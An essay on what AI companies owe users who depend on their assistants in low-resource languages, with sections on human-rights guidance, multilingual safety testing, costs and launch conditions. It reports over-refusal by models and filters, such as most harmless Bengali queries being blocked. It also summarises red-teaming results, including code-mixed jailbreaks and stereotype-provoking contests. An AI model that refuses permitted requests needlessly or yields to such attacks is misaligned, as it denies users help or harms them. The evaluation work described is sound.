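In an ordinary market, customers who get bad answers can move to a rival, which gives the company a commercial reason to improve. That pressure disappears if they can't move. A pharmacist must hand out the right medicine whether the pharmacy is one of many in a city or the only one in a remote valley. But the city pharmacist can reasonably send away a customer whose language nobody in the shop speaks, because there is another pharmacy nearby, while the valley pharmacist has much less excuse. Being the main source therefore adds most to a company's duties to cover more languages, handle complaints and keep the service running, and less to its duty to give accurate answers. No stand-alone assistant yet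 seems to be the gateway for a whole country, so this argument currently applies to smaller groups at most.

A company that tries to become the main source gains users and data from that position, and has a chance to check its product before people rely on it. A company that becomes the only source because its rivals went bankrupt has no such chance. But offering a product for free wrongs nobody in itself, and people may also come to depend on a product simply because they like it, which leaves them just as exposed to its errors. The case that a company owes more therefore doesn't depend on whether it sought the role, though seeking it strengthens the case.

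The number of users affects which precautions are reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that testing and monitoring an assistant in one language costs $400,000 a year. That is $20 per user if 20,000 people use the assistant in that language, and 8 cents per user if 5 million do. In general, a precaution with a fixed cost C is worth paying for when

C < N × r × h

A precaution prevents, on average, N × r × h worth of harm a year, where N is the number of users, r is the amount by which the precaution lowers each user's yearly chance of serious harm, and h is the cost of such a harm in money. Because this benefit grows with the number of users, a precaution that is too expensive for a small service can be worth its price for a large one.

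However, this formula favours widely spoken languages. Speakers of a small language may each face a greater risk and still get the lowest priority because there are few of them. A parent whose child gets a dangerous dose has the same complaint whether the assistant misled one family or a million. Serving more people makes it harder for a company to justify skipping a precaution, but it doesn't change what the company owes each person.

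The Myanmar case only partly supports the premise that companies can foresee the harm. The UN mission wanted Facebook's experience there to serve as a case study for the company's operations worldwide, according to the recommendations reproduced by Sri Lanka Brief. Companies have therefore had some warning about languages their staff can't read. But users wrote the posts in Myanmar, while an AI assistant's answers come from a model. Tests that found unsafe answers in Yoruba or harmful health advice in Hausa give a deployer more direct warning. Most of those tests used small or old models, so they are a reason to check a new assistant in such languages, but they don't prove that it is dangerous.

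### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) is the main international standard for what companies owe the people they affect. The principles apply to companies of every size and industry, but they create no new obligations in international law. Under the principles, states should protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy.

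To respect human rights, a company has to avoid infringing them and address any harm it is involved in. An assistant could affect the right to health by giving dangerous medical advice, or the right to receive information by withholding facts. The company keeps this responsibility even where the government fails to meet its own. It also can't make up for harm with good works, so free subscriptions for students wouldn't excuse dangerous answers to patients.

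Being the main source matters because it can make harm more severe. The principles have no separate category for dominant companies. Companies judge severity by scale, scope and irremediability. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* explains scale as how grave the harm is, scope as how far it reaches (for example, how many people it affects), and irremediability as the extent to which nobody can restore the victims to their earlier situation.

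If an assistant gives a million people the wrong opening hours for a clinic, the scope is wide, but the harm is mostly slight and ends once the hours are corrected. If it tells 200 parents the wrong dose of a medicine for their children, the scope is much smaller, but the error could kill a child. A company that can't fix both errors at once should fix the dose first, because the principles give priority to harm that is most severe or that delay would make irreversible.

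When a service becomes a gateway, its errors have a wider scope because they affect more people. They can also be harder to undo, because people with no second source find out later. The scale of the harm to each person doesn't change, since a wrong dose is just as dangerous to a child whose parents have other sources. The principles therefore support a stronger duty for a gateway, but they also require a small service to act if its errors could be fatal.

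Companies should assess these risks before they enter a market or launch a product, and again when, for instance, social tensions rise. They should consult the people who might be affected, taking account of their language.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

A company's duties in response to harm depend on how it was involved. A company causes harm when its own actions or omissions produce it. It contributes to harm when its activities combine with someone else's to produce it, or when they help or encourage another party to do harm. The OECD adds that a contribution must be substantial. A company is directly linked to harm when it has not contributed, but a business partner has caused harm connected to the company's products, services or operations.

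A company that causes harm should stop and provide a remedy. One that contributes to harm should end its contribution, use its influence over the others involved and help with the remedy. A company that is only linked to the harm, as BSR judged Facebook to be in Myanmar, should still use its influence but need not provide a remedy.

The OECD illustrates the boundary between contributing to a harm and being linked to it with a hypothetical company that sells software for monitoring workers. One buyer, already fined for illegal union busting, uses the software to identify and dismiss organisers. The seller has contributed to this harm because it built the product without enough safeguards and the buyer's record made abuse likely. A university then gets the same software for a productivity study and secretly monitors its own staff. The seller had no good reason to expect this, so it has not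 contributed. A company that is only linked to a harm may also become a contributor if, for example, it learns that a supplier mistreats workers and keeps buying without taking any action.

The UN human rights office runs a project called B-Tech that applies the principles to technology companies. According to its paper *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), a company can cause or contribute to harm even when a third party uses its product to do it. B-Tech counts design, promotion and deployment among a company's own activities. A company that pays for free data is promoting its assistant, so people's resulting reliance on it is partly the company's own doing.

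UN guidance also covers generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) announced three papers, including a classification of human rights harms. The papers apply the principles to suppliers, developers and the organisations that use the systems. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) covers companies and governments that deploy AI built by others. It mainly concerns systems for specific tasks, such as screening job applicants, rather than general assistants.

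None of this guidance seems to set a separate standard for gateways, and because it is voluntary, companies can follow it selectively. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* welcomes the OECD's approach but criticises the text for not identifying AI's many risks. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) reports that B-Tech was still working on a guide for individual products in July 2026. At a UN event that month, Research ICT Africa's director, Pria Chetty, argued that a product can meet every rule in the country that designed it and "still fail the community that receives it".

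### The AI company, the operator and the government

Suppose a parent uses free data to ask an assistant how much medicine a feverish child can take, and the model answers in Amharic with a dangerous dose. If one company built and runs the assistant, that company caused the error, because its model wrote the dose. The OECD reasons similarly about a company whose model leaks users' private data. If a user asks for a leaflet that incites violence against a minority and hands it out, the user causes the harm. The company contributes to it if such requests were foreseeable and it left out reasonable safeguards in the user's language.

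When an operator puts another company's model in its own app, as Grameenphone does, both companies have responsibilities. The developer knows more about the model's weaknesses, while the operator chose the model and knows its customers. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights recommends that buyers use their contracts to demand documentation from developers. One small operator may have little influence over a company like OpenAI, so the Working Group also suggests that buyers act together.

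An operator that only waives the data charge is harder to classify. At launch, it is probably just linked to the dangerous dose through its partner. But it also set the prices that made the answer free and the hospital's page expensive, so it contributed to the parent's inability to check the answer. If customers report dangerous answers and the operator keeps advertising the offer, it may then be contributing to the errors too.

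The operator can reduce this risk without the AI company's help by also making a few health and news sites free. Ending the offer could be worse, because customers with no data left would lose the assistant and gain nothing. Under the United Nations principles, a company deciding whether to leave a partner should consider any harm that leaving would do.

A government that sponsors an assistant has wider obligations, because states must protect people's rights as well as respect them. The principles call for extra steps when a company receives substantial state support. When a state contracts out a service that may affect human rights, it should make its expectations of the company clear in the contract and arrange independent monitoring. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that in June 2026 the UN human rights office also recommended transparency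 and access to remedies when governments buy AI.

The Working Group points out that people usually can't leave a public service as they might leave a business. Malta's programme is different because taking part is voluntary. The state's obligation would become much stronger if it closed a benefits helpline and told callers to ask the assistant. Even now, a government that gives subscriptions to tens of thousands of people is in a good position to demand that the assistant be tested in their language.

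One party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. According to the OECD, each company should do its part without shifting it to others. An AI company is still responsible for testing in Maltese even if the government forgets to ask for it.

### Would companies abandon small languages?

Suppose an assistant has 300,000 users in one language and earns 50 cents a year from each, while testing and monitoring in that language cost $400,000 a year. The company would lose $250,000 a year by meeting its obligations, and it could avoid the loss by dropping the language. A duty that applies only to companies that serve a language also gives other companies a reason not to start serving it. The speakers might end up with no assistant, or with a cheap model that gives much worse answers.

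Supporters can reply that the duty is proportionate. The UN principles allow a company's measures to vary with its size, and the OECD describes its approach as a standard of improvement rather than perfection. A company could start with the most serious risks and share the cost with operators, governments and rivals that need the same tests. Large companies can also use profits from elsewhere to pay for safety work in languages with few speakers.

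This reply works well for Hausa and Amharic, which have tens of millions of speakers, but it is much weaker for a language with 50,000. Much of the cost stays the same however few speakers there are, and the principles call for adequate measures even from small companies if the possible harm is severe. A rich company can afford the loss, but it can also choose to leave. Without public money, speakers of some languages will have to choose between an assistant that nobody has properly tested and no assistant.

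### Is protecting people the state's job?

If a foreign company's safety team decides which claims about an election or the army are too dangerous to repeat, it has a power over public life that no citizen gave it. Voters can't remove that team as they can a government. Asking companies to protect the public may also let governments neglect their own duties. According to CADE, the UN human rights office stresses that states can't treat AI governance as a matter for companies alone.

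Under the UN principles, a company's responsibility doesn't depend on whether the state is able or willing to act. Myanmar is the clearest example. The state's own army was attacking the Rohingya, so leaving their protection to the state would have left them unprotected. A company also has information that a government lacks, because only the company can search its logs for dangerous answers.

That is a convincing reason for companies to act, but it doesn't settle whose standards they should apply. On medicine, a company can usually follow national or international guidelines. There is no comparable authority on a president's record or the history of a civil war. A company that settles such questions for most of a population has the kind of power the objection is about. It can limit the problem by describing the main positions, though it still has to choose which ones to include.

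### Refusals and censorship

A company that gets blamed for harmful answers but not for missing ones will tend to refuse too often. When an assistant declines a harmless question, someone with five other sources loses a minute, but a prepaid customer with no data may not get an answer at all.

A government that wants to suppress criticism can call it incitement and demand that the company meet its safety duty. When most people get their information through one gateway, the government can also pressure one company instead of dozens of newspapers. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’* reports that Irene Khan, in her final report as the UN's expert on freedom of expression, warned that the commercial and political interests of a few governments and technology companies are eroding that freedom.

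Needless refusals should count as safety failures too, so that a company can't meet its duty by saying less. Under the UN principles, a company facing a conflict between local law and human rights should honour those rights as far as it can and be able to show what it did. For example, it could tell users when a law prevents an answer and publish the demands it receives from governments.

A company can't always disclose a government's demands, because the government may forbid it or threaten to block the assistant. The company can then either give answers it knows are incomplete or resist and leave people without their main source. Either choice does more harm when people have few alternatives. Counting needless refusals also requires someone to decide which questions are legitimate, and the government and its critics may disagree about that.

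### Is a flawed assistant better than none?

People who dislike a free assistant can ignore it, so offering it seems unlikely to make them worse off. Without it, someone who lives far from a clinic may have only a neighbour's guess to go on. If a company delays its launch for more testing, people who would have received good answers in the meantime go without them, and some may be hurt as a result. It also seems odd to ask more of a company that offers poor people an imperfect service than of one that offers them nothing.

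That the assistant is better than nothing is a strong argument for launching it, but a weaker one for launching it without precautions. A charity clinic must sterilise its needles even if its patients would otherwise get no treatment, because it can prevent infection at modest cost and they can't. The comparison with nothing may also become inaccurate over time, since the assistant may drive local newsrooms out of business.

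The OECD allows a company to weigh a safety measure against the benefits of deploying the system. This can be reconciled with the UN principle that good works don't make up for harm if that principle rules out credit for separate good deeds, while the OECD is comparing ways of offering the same product. A difficulty remains because the people who benefit from the right answers are not the ones injured by the wrong ones.

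When a precaution costs little, the company should take it, because people don't have to give up access in exchange for safety. If a precaution would cost so much that the company would withdraw, imperfect access is better than none, provided that the assistant is more reliable than what people would use instead and the company tells them the assistant is untested in their language.

### What should trigger the extra duty?

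A stronger duty needs a starting point. It could begin when a service reaches a certain share of the population, when people come to depend on it, or when the company subsidises it or bundles it with something people already use.

Suppose that in a country of 2 million people, an AI company and a mobile operator make an assistant free of data charges. After a year it has 120,000 users, and 30,000 of them look things up almost nowhere else. The table compares this plan with two real cases. It uses a threshold of 10% of the population because no service in a country this small could reach the EU's threshold of 45 million users for very large search engines.

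| Case | Used by 10% of the population | People depend on it | The company subsidised or bundled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free plan in the imagined country | No (6%) | Yes, 30,000 people | Yes |
| Malta's free subscriptions, 2026 | No (5–6%) | No evidence of it | Yes, with the state |
| Facebook in Myanmar, 2015 | Perhaps (15% at most) | Yes | Mostly the work of operators and phone shops |

User share is the easiest of these to verify, but it does not cover the imagined plan. It also would not have covered Facebook in Ethiopia, where fewer than 10% of the population used it. In Myanmar, many people had several Facebook accounts, so the company could have argued in 2015 that it was below the threshold. A duty based on user share also starts only after people have formed their habits.

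Basing the extra obligations on dependence fits the moral argument best, because they would cover the 30,000 people who can't protect themselves but not a popular service that its users could easily leave. But nobody can measure dependence before launch. Afterwards, the evidence is in the records of the operator and the AI company, which have little reason to look for it if finding it would increase their obligations.

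A subsidy or a bundling deal is visible from the first day, when the company can still change its plans. But if only such deals triggered the duty, a student discount that hardly anyone used would carry the same duty as three years of free ChatGPT data in Kyrgyzstan. Companies might respond by cancelling offers that help people with little money. They could also avoid the duty by letting others distribute their product, as mobile operators and phone shops largely did for Facebook in Myanmar.

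The triggers work better together. A subsidy or bundling deal should oblige the company to check the assistant in the local languages before launch and measure dependence afterwards, and the degree of dependence should decide how much more the company owes. User share can be the trigger for services that grow without such a deal. In the imagined country, the company would have to start checking before it had any users there, and would owe more once the operator's records showed the 30,000. If the two companies refused to examine their records, it would be fair to presume that people depend on the assistant, because only they have the records that could show otherwise.

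## What should be tested in each language, and when?

A company that arranges free data for its assistant, or builds it into an app people already use, should test the assistant before launch in every language its new users are likely to speak. Native speakers should write the questions and judge the answers. A reasonable test takes about 1,100 questions and 370 hours of work per language, which a large AI company can easily afford. Handling complaints after launch will probably cost much more than testing.

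### Listing the languages people use

Suppose an operator plans to make an assistant free of data charges in Ethiopia. It needs to know which languages people there use and also how its customers write on their phones. They may mix Amharic and English in one sentence, type Amharic in Latin letters or prefer to send voice messages. Some phones may store text in a non-standard way, as phones with the Zawgyi font did in Myanmar. The operator could learn most of this by talking to its call-centre staff and to customers in markets and clinics.

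Most existing tests ignore such differences. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Of the 27 that measure safety, 18 cover only standard written language. Almost all 37 use only text, so they provide little evidence about an assistant that people speak to.

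One benchmark in the review, CSRT, mixes several languages within a sentence. Harmful requests written this way succeeded 46.7% more often than the same requests in English. On another, IndoSafety, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in local languages such as Javanese.

The filters that companies put around a model can fail in the same way. RabakBench tests filters in Singapore's languages and scores them from 0 to 100, based on how many harmful messages they catch and how many of the messages they flag are actually harmful. WildGuard scored 78.89 in Singlish, the local mix of English with other languages, but 2.32 in Tamil. A company that tested it only in Singlish would conclude that it worked, although many customers in Singapore speak Tamil.

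No company can test thousands of languages equally thoroughly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, suggests full testing for some languages, basic testing for others and a minimum safety standard for the rest. It recommends covering more languages when testing for deliberate misuse, since an attacker can pick any language. The brief is about AI help with weapons and cyberattacks, but these three levels also suit a general assistant. For such an assistant, languages whose speakers have few other sources of information should get higher priority, even if they have fewer speakers.

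### What goes wrong with translated tests

The cheapest way to test an assistant in Amharic is to translate an English test, but the translation may be wrong. SafetyBench, which introduced a test in Chinese and English, reports that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe material and altered some of the unsafe answers. LinguaSafe combined machine translation with rewriting by an AI model and corrections by people. According to Mustafa and Wu, this cut the share of faulty translations from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay.

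The Canadian team in the governments' joint test of ten languages had similar trouble with Cantonese. Translation software kept producing Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct the text heavily. A question can also be pointless in another country even when it is translated correctly. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Vij and colleagues report that the team judged the answers by Canadian law, and the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

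More seriously, a translated test includes only the dangers its English-language writers thought of. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak et al., 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India but much rarer in parts of the West. A health test translated from English may leave out the questions Indian patients ask about it. Changing a few names doesn't fix this. CultureGuard's developers adapted English material for India with changes such as replacing the American social security number with Aadhaar, the Indian identity number, but kept the original categories of harm.

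IndoSafety, by contrast, added seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 53% of the prompts in FLAMES, a Chinese test that draws on local values, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two simpler Chinese tests. Some of that difference must come from FLAMES's trickier prompts, so the figures don't show how much its local content matters.

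Few safety tests focus on the languages that most need them. In Mustafa and Wu's review, only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks concentrate on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 benchmarks of general ability. So researchers know how to collect questions in these languages but have seldom done so to study safety. Even *Global-MMLU*, a general-knowledge test in 42 languages, omits Burmese and Khmer, though it includes Amharic and Yoruba, according to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026).

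Mustafa and Wu also scored every benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities. A second rater who independently scored a sample gave the same score only 51% of the time, but was within one point 92% of the time. The scores are too rough to rank individual benchmarks, but good enough to show that most benchmarks neglect dialects and mixed speech.

### Asking native speakers to write the prompts

The company should instead ask native speakers to write questions about dangers they know. In Ethiopia, the writers could include nurses, teachers, election observers and people from each group that fought in the recent war. A Tigrayan writer may recognise a threat that an Amhara writer would take for ordinary political argument, or the reverse. A second speaker should then check that each question is clear and realistic.

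Other projects show that this is feasible. For AraSafe, 110 native Arabic speakers in eight countries wrote 12,000 prompts, though about two-thirds of the writers came from Egypt. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote the 3,000 items in BengaliMoralBench. In India, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built a set of health tests called Samiksha with help from community health workers, who know which words patients use and how long they want answers to be.

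Group exercises can also find problems quickly. In late 2024 Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, invited people from nine Asian countries to provoke AI models into repeating stereotypes in regional languages. More than 350 took part and succeeded over 1,000 times, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Such a contest can't show how common the problems are, because participants keep trying until something works.

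A smaller translated set is still useful for comparing languages. If the Amharic writers happen to ask harder questions than the English writers, the assistant will score lower in Amharic even if it is equally capable in both languages. Asking it the same questions in both languages helps show whether this has happened, provided native speakers have corrected the translation.

The company should keep part of the test secret and replace some questions regularly. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well on them without being any safer. Translating a public English test doesn't solve this, since a model may have seen the original.

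### Measuring unsafe answers, needless refusals and accuracy

Each language needs three sets of test questions. The first has requests the assistant should decline or handle carefully, such as one for a leaflet calling for attacks on a minority. The second has harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how a journalist can report on that leaflet. The third has factual questions with known answers, such as how much of a medicine a feverish child can take.

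LinguaSafe shows why the harmless questions are needed. Claude was less likely to give unsafe answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more likely to treat harmless requests as dangerous. Filters can make this mistake far more often. CSRT tested filters that block text a model scores as statistically unusual, on the theory that attacks tend to look unusual. They blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of those in mixed languages. Mustafa and Wu found that only 5 of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measure such errors.

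Counting refusals also misses answers that accept a dangerous assumption. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for this. If a parent asks how best to give a baby a toxic herb that "everyone uses", the assistant needs to correct the parent but doesn't need to refuse. The writers should therefore include questions with a false or dangerous premise in every set.

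Evaluators need separate labels for answers that are unintelligible, off the subject or in the wrong language. Otherwise, a meaningless reply counts as safe. The governments added a "not applicable" label partway through their joint test for this kind of reason, and Vij and colleagues recommend adding more categories in future.

The Frontier Model Forum advises testing the model and the finished product separately. If the model handles an Amharic question well but the app blocks it, the fault is in the app's filter.

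### Who should judge the answers

Many researchers use AI judges to save time. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) used GPT-4o to translate 500 English queries into nine languages, and people checked a random 3% of the responses. That may be acceptable for comparing training methods, but it is too little for deciding whether to launch a product.

The best evidence on AI judges comes from two joint tests by government institutes in an international network founded in 2024. Vij and colleagues describe the first, a test of ordinary conversations led by Singapore. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and the table compares that part with the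 conversation test.

| | Conversations | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Test items per language | up to 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Average share of acceptable results, better model | 85.1% | about 46% |
| Average share of acceptable results, weaker model | 73.7% | about 23% |
| How often an AI judge and people disagreed | up to 18.9%, depending on the language | 15–41%, depending on the judge and language |

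The institutes used different models and topics in the two tests, so the lower results for agents don't prove that agents are less safe. Some failures also had little to do with safety. In English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks, and in other languages a mistranslated tool could stop the agent from working.

In the conversation test, the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). Disagreement was 5% or less in the other four languages, including Kiswahili, a lower-resourced language. But in the agent test, disagreement was highest in Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi. A company therefore can't assume that a judge that works in one language, or on one kind of test, will work in other languages or on other tests.

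The AI judge most often went wrong when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and advised talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted this because of the warning, while the human rater thought the answer encouraged a violation of the man's privacy.

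Such mistakes matter a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose an AI judge misses half of all unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 2% of answers are unsafe in one language and 6% in another, the judge will report rates of about 5.9% and 7.7%. The two languages will look similar even though unsafe answers are three times as common in the second.

Human reviewers can also be unreliable. In the Korean part of the conversation test, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Two native speakers should therefore rate each answer without seeing each other's verdict or the AI judge's, and a third should settle disagreements. Once the company has compared the AI judge's verdicts with human ratings in that language, the judge can help, for example by picking out answers for people to check.

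### How many prompts are enough

If testers ask 300 independent questions and find no dangerous answers, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. This bound applies only to questions like those in the test, which are riskier than most of what people ask.

It takes more questions to compare two languages. A standard formula for the number needed in each is

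n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. For rates of 2% and 6%, n is about 373 prompts per language. Telling 2% from 4% would take about 1,140 because the difference is half as large.

These numbers assume that each question provides new information. If the testers write five versions of one question about a child's fever, an assistant that gets one wrong will probably get others wrong too. The number of questions must then increase by a factor of

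1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of versions and r is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five versions and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the comparison needs about 820 prompts per language. Likewise, 300 prompts with no failures would provide only as much evidence as about 136 independent ones, and the true failure rate could be as high as 2.2%. Asking the same question several times helps show how consistent the answers are, but it doesn't replace new questions.

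By this standard, many published tests are small. In the agent test, a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks could be off by about 8 percentage points in either direction. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that 156 tasks are too few for firm conclusions about individual languages, and point out that a 2% difference is about three tasks.

### What it would cost

Each language needs 1,119 prompts, with 373 in each of the three sets. The best available guide to pay is RTP-LX, a test in 28 languages. Mustafa and Wu report that professionals were paid $19 to $54 an hour to adapt its prompts. The table uses estimates of 12 minutes to write and check each prompt and 4 minutes for each of two people to rate the answer. These times are guesses, and factual questions that need research would take longer.

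| Work | Hours per language | 20 languages at $19 an hour | 20 languages at $54 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking prompts | 224 | $85,000 | $242,000 |
| Rating answers | 149 | $57,000 | $161,000 |
| Total | 373 | $142,000 | $403,000 |

Testing one language would cost about $7,000 to $20,000. Even for a language with 50,000 users, that is 14 to 40 cents per user. The estimate leaves out managers, software and doctors to check the medical answers, so the full cost might be two or three times as high. Testing a new version of the model would cost less, because the company could reuse most of the prompts and pay mainly for ratings.

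Staff to handle complaints would cost more. Two full-time people per language, each working 2,000 hours a year, would cost $76,000 to $216,000 a year at the same rates, or $1.5 million to $4.3 million for 20 languages. That would be a small expense for Google or OpenAI but could be a large one for a local operator. In languages with few speakers, part-time staff or a service shared between companies would make more sense.

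### Setting conditions for the launch

The company should write down the conditions before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the assistant achieved. For example, it could require no life-threatening errors in 300 questions about medicines and emergencies, which the writers would include in the harmless and factual sets. It could also allow at most 5 unsafe answers to the 373 harmful requests, which would give 95% confidence that the true unsafe response rate is below 3%.

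A weaker condition, such as "not significantly worse than English", would let a company pass more easily by using fewer test prompts. With only 50 prompts per language, even a large difference would often fail to reach statistical significance. The burden should be on the company to show that the assistant is safe enough.

The strict rule would fail an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, 78% of the time, because it would make at least one error in 300 questions that often. The company could allow one failure if it asked roughly 470 questions. It should still find out why that failure happened, because giving a wrong dose to everyone who asks is much worse than making an occasional error.

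The limits for accuracy and needless refusals should depend on what people would use instead. An assistant that answers 90% of farming questions correctly may be a great help in a village with no adviser. With 373 questions, the testers could estimate that accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. To set a sensible limit, they would also need to ask some of the same questions of the nurses, shopkeepers or radio programmes that people now rely on.

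The company should launch in a language only if it also has staff who can read complaints in that language and a way to correct a dangerous answer within hours. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the standing instructions or the filters, and add new questions before an election, during an epidemic or when violence breaks out.

### When a language fails

Suppose the assistant does well in Amharic but fails in Tigrinya. The company could delay the launch in Tigrinya, block sensitive topics, send people with sensitive questions to a human service, or launch with a warning.

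Whether a delay helps or harms people depends on what they do in the meantime. For example, 100,000 Tigrinya speakers might each have one health question a month and, until the assistant launches, ask neighbours who are wrong 6% of the time. A three-month delay would then lead to 6,000 extra wrong answers if the assistant is wrong 4% of the time, but prevent 12,000 if it is wrong 10% of the time. A delay in one language is also hard to enforce, because people may type Tigrinya into an assistant that launched in Amharic.

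Blocking sensitive topics lets people use the assistant for homework or letters while the company improves its medical answers. But the software has to recognise a medical question in Tigrinya, the language the assistant has just failed in. A crude filter can also block nearly everything, as the Bengali results show. People would lose useful answers along with dangerous ones. A block on political topics would also suit a government that wants less criticism.

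Where a human service exists, sending people to it is the best option for urgent medical questions and suicidal thoughts, but also the most expensive. If 5% of the 100,000 users called a helpline once a month for ten minutes each, staff would spend about 830 hours a month on the phone, which would cost $16,000 to $45,000 at the pay rates above. The call must be free, since a customer who can't pay for data may not be able to pay for a call. The company should also test the number by calling it, both day and night, before referring suicidal people to it.

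A warning is easy to add and keeps the whole service available. It is reasonable when the assistant is clumsy or sometimes wrong about minor things. It is a poor safeguard against wrong medicine doses, because the people who most need to check an answer often can't. The warning should be in the user's language, have a spoken version, and state plainly which kinds of answers have failed.

For most languages, a combination of measures would work best. If the assistant fails mostly on health questions, the company could launch it but send those questions to a free helpline and put a warning on all other answers. If the assistant often misunderstands ordinary questions, the company should wait to launch, because no filter or warning would make the assistant useful.

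### After the launch

Even a thorough test will miss local rumours and new slang, so once people are using the assistant, native speakers should read a random sample of conversations every month, with names and other personal details removed. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including one. The reviewers should therefore also take larger samples from conversations about health, elections and ethnic conflict.

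Users should be able to complain in the language they asked in, by voice if they prefer, and without paying for data. The company should review complaints about possible deaths or violence first and tell users what it decided. A low number of complaints may only mean that the complaint button is hard to find. The company can check by sending test complaints from ordinary accounts, much as Human Rights Myanmar did with Facebook posts, and timing the replies.

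When staff confirm an error, they should first stop the assistant from repeating it, for example with a temporary instruction or a corrected source. They should then ask the question in other wordings and languages, since the same mistake may occur there. If the wrong answer could have hurt someone, the company should use its logs to notify the people who received it. The logs need protection because a government could use them to find out who has been asking about protests. Every confirmed error should also become a new test question, to keep it from returning in a later version of the model.

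Researchers know little about how well their tests predict such problems. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, only S-Eval was reported to have been used in a working commercial system. Comparing complaints in each language with the pre-launch test results would show whether the tests predicted the problems users reported.

### What companies publish now

The leading companies already do some of this. Anthropic reports harmless answers and unnecessary refusals together in its system card for Claude Opus 5, and has added a test of longer conversations about elections. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also covers unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, and uses requests drawn from real conversations. These measurements are sensible and would also work in Amharic or Hausa.

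Results by language are harder to find. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1, for example, are combined. The system card for OpenAI's older GPT-4o was more specific about ability. OpenAI worked with outside researchers to test reading and reasoning in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. On translated school science questions, the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English, 58.5% in Hausa and 42.7% in Amharic. These scores show where the model was weak, but the questions didn't test what it would tell someone in danger. A company that advertises a model in Swahili, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, should publish its Swahili safety results separately.

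At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta announced voluntary, non-binding commitments (The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists the signatories). One was to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). A company could arguably meet this commitment by translating an old English test into a few more languages.

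Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities that helped with the tests what has improved. They also want independent groups to run their own tests. Some companies already give outside researchers access to their models, but the companies choose which researchers get it. An independent team could write its own questions in Tigrinya and put them to the free app, as any customer can. To test the model without the app's filters, it would need the company's permission. It would also need protection from legal threats if it published what it found.

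## What do existing laws require?

No country seems to have a law that requires more of a company because people depend on its AI assistant. The European Union comes closest. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses in the EU, because so many people there use it to search the web. Elsewhere, people mostly have to rely on general rules about consumer protection, competition and data prices. These can stop some harmful practices, but they don't clearly require a company to test an assistant in its users' languages.

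### How ChatGPT became a very large search engine

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Search companies must publish their user numbers at least every six months. When a service reaches the threshold, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate it as "very large", and the extra duties begin four months after designation. If the service stays below the threshold for a year, the Commission ends the designation.

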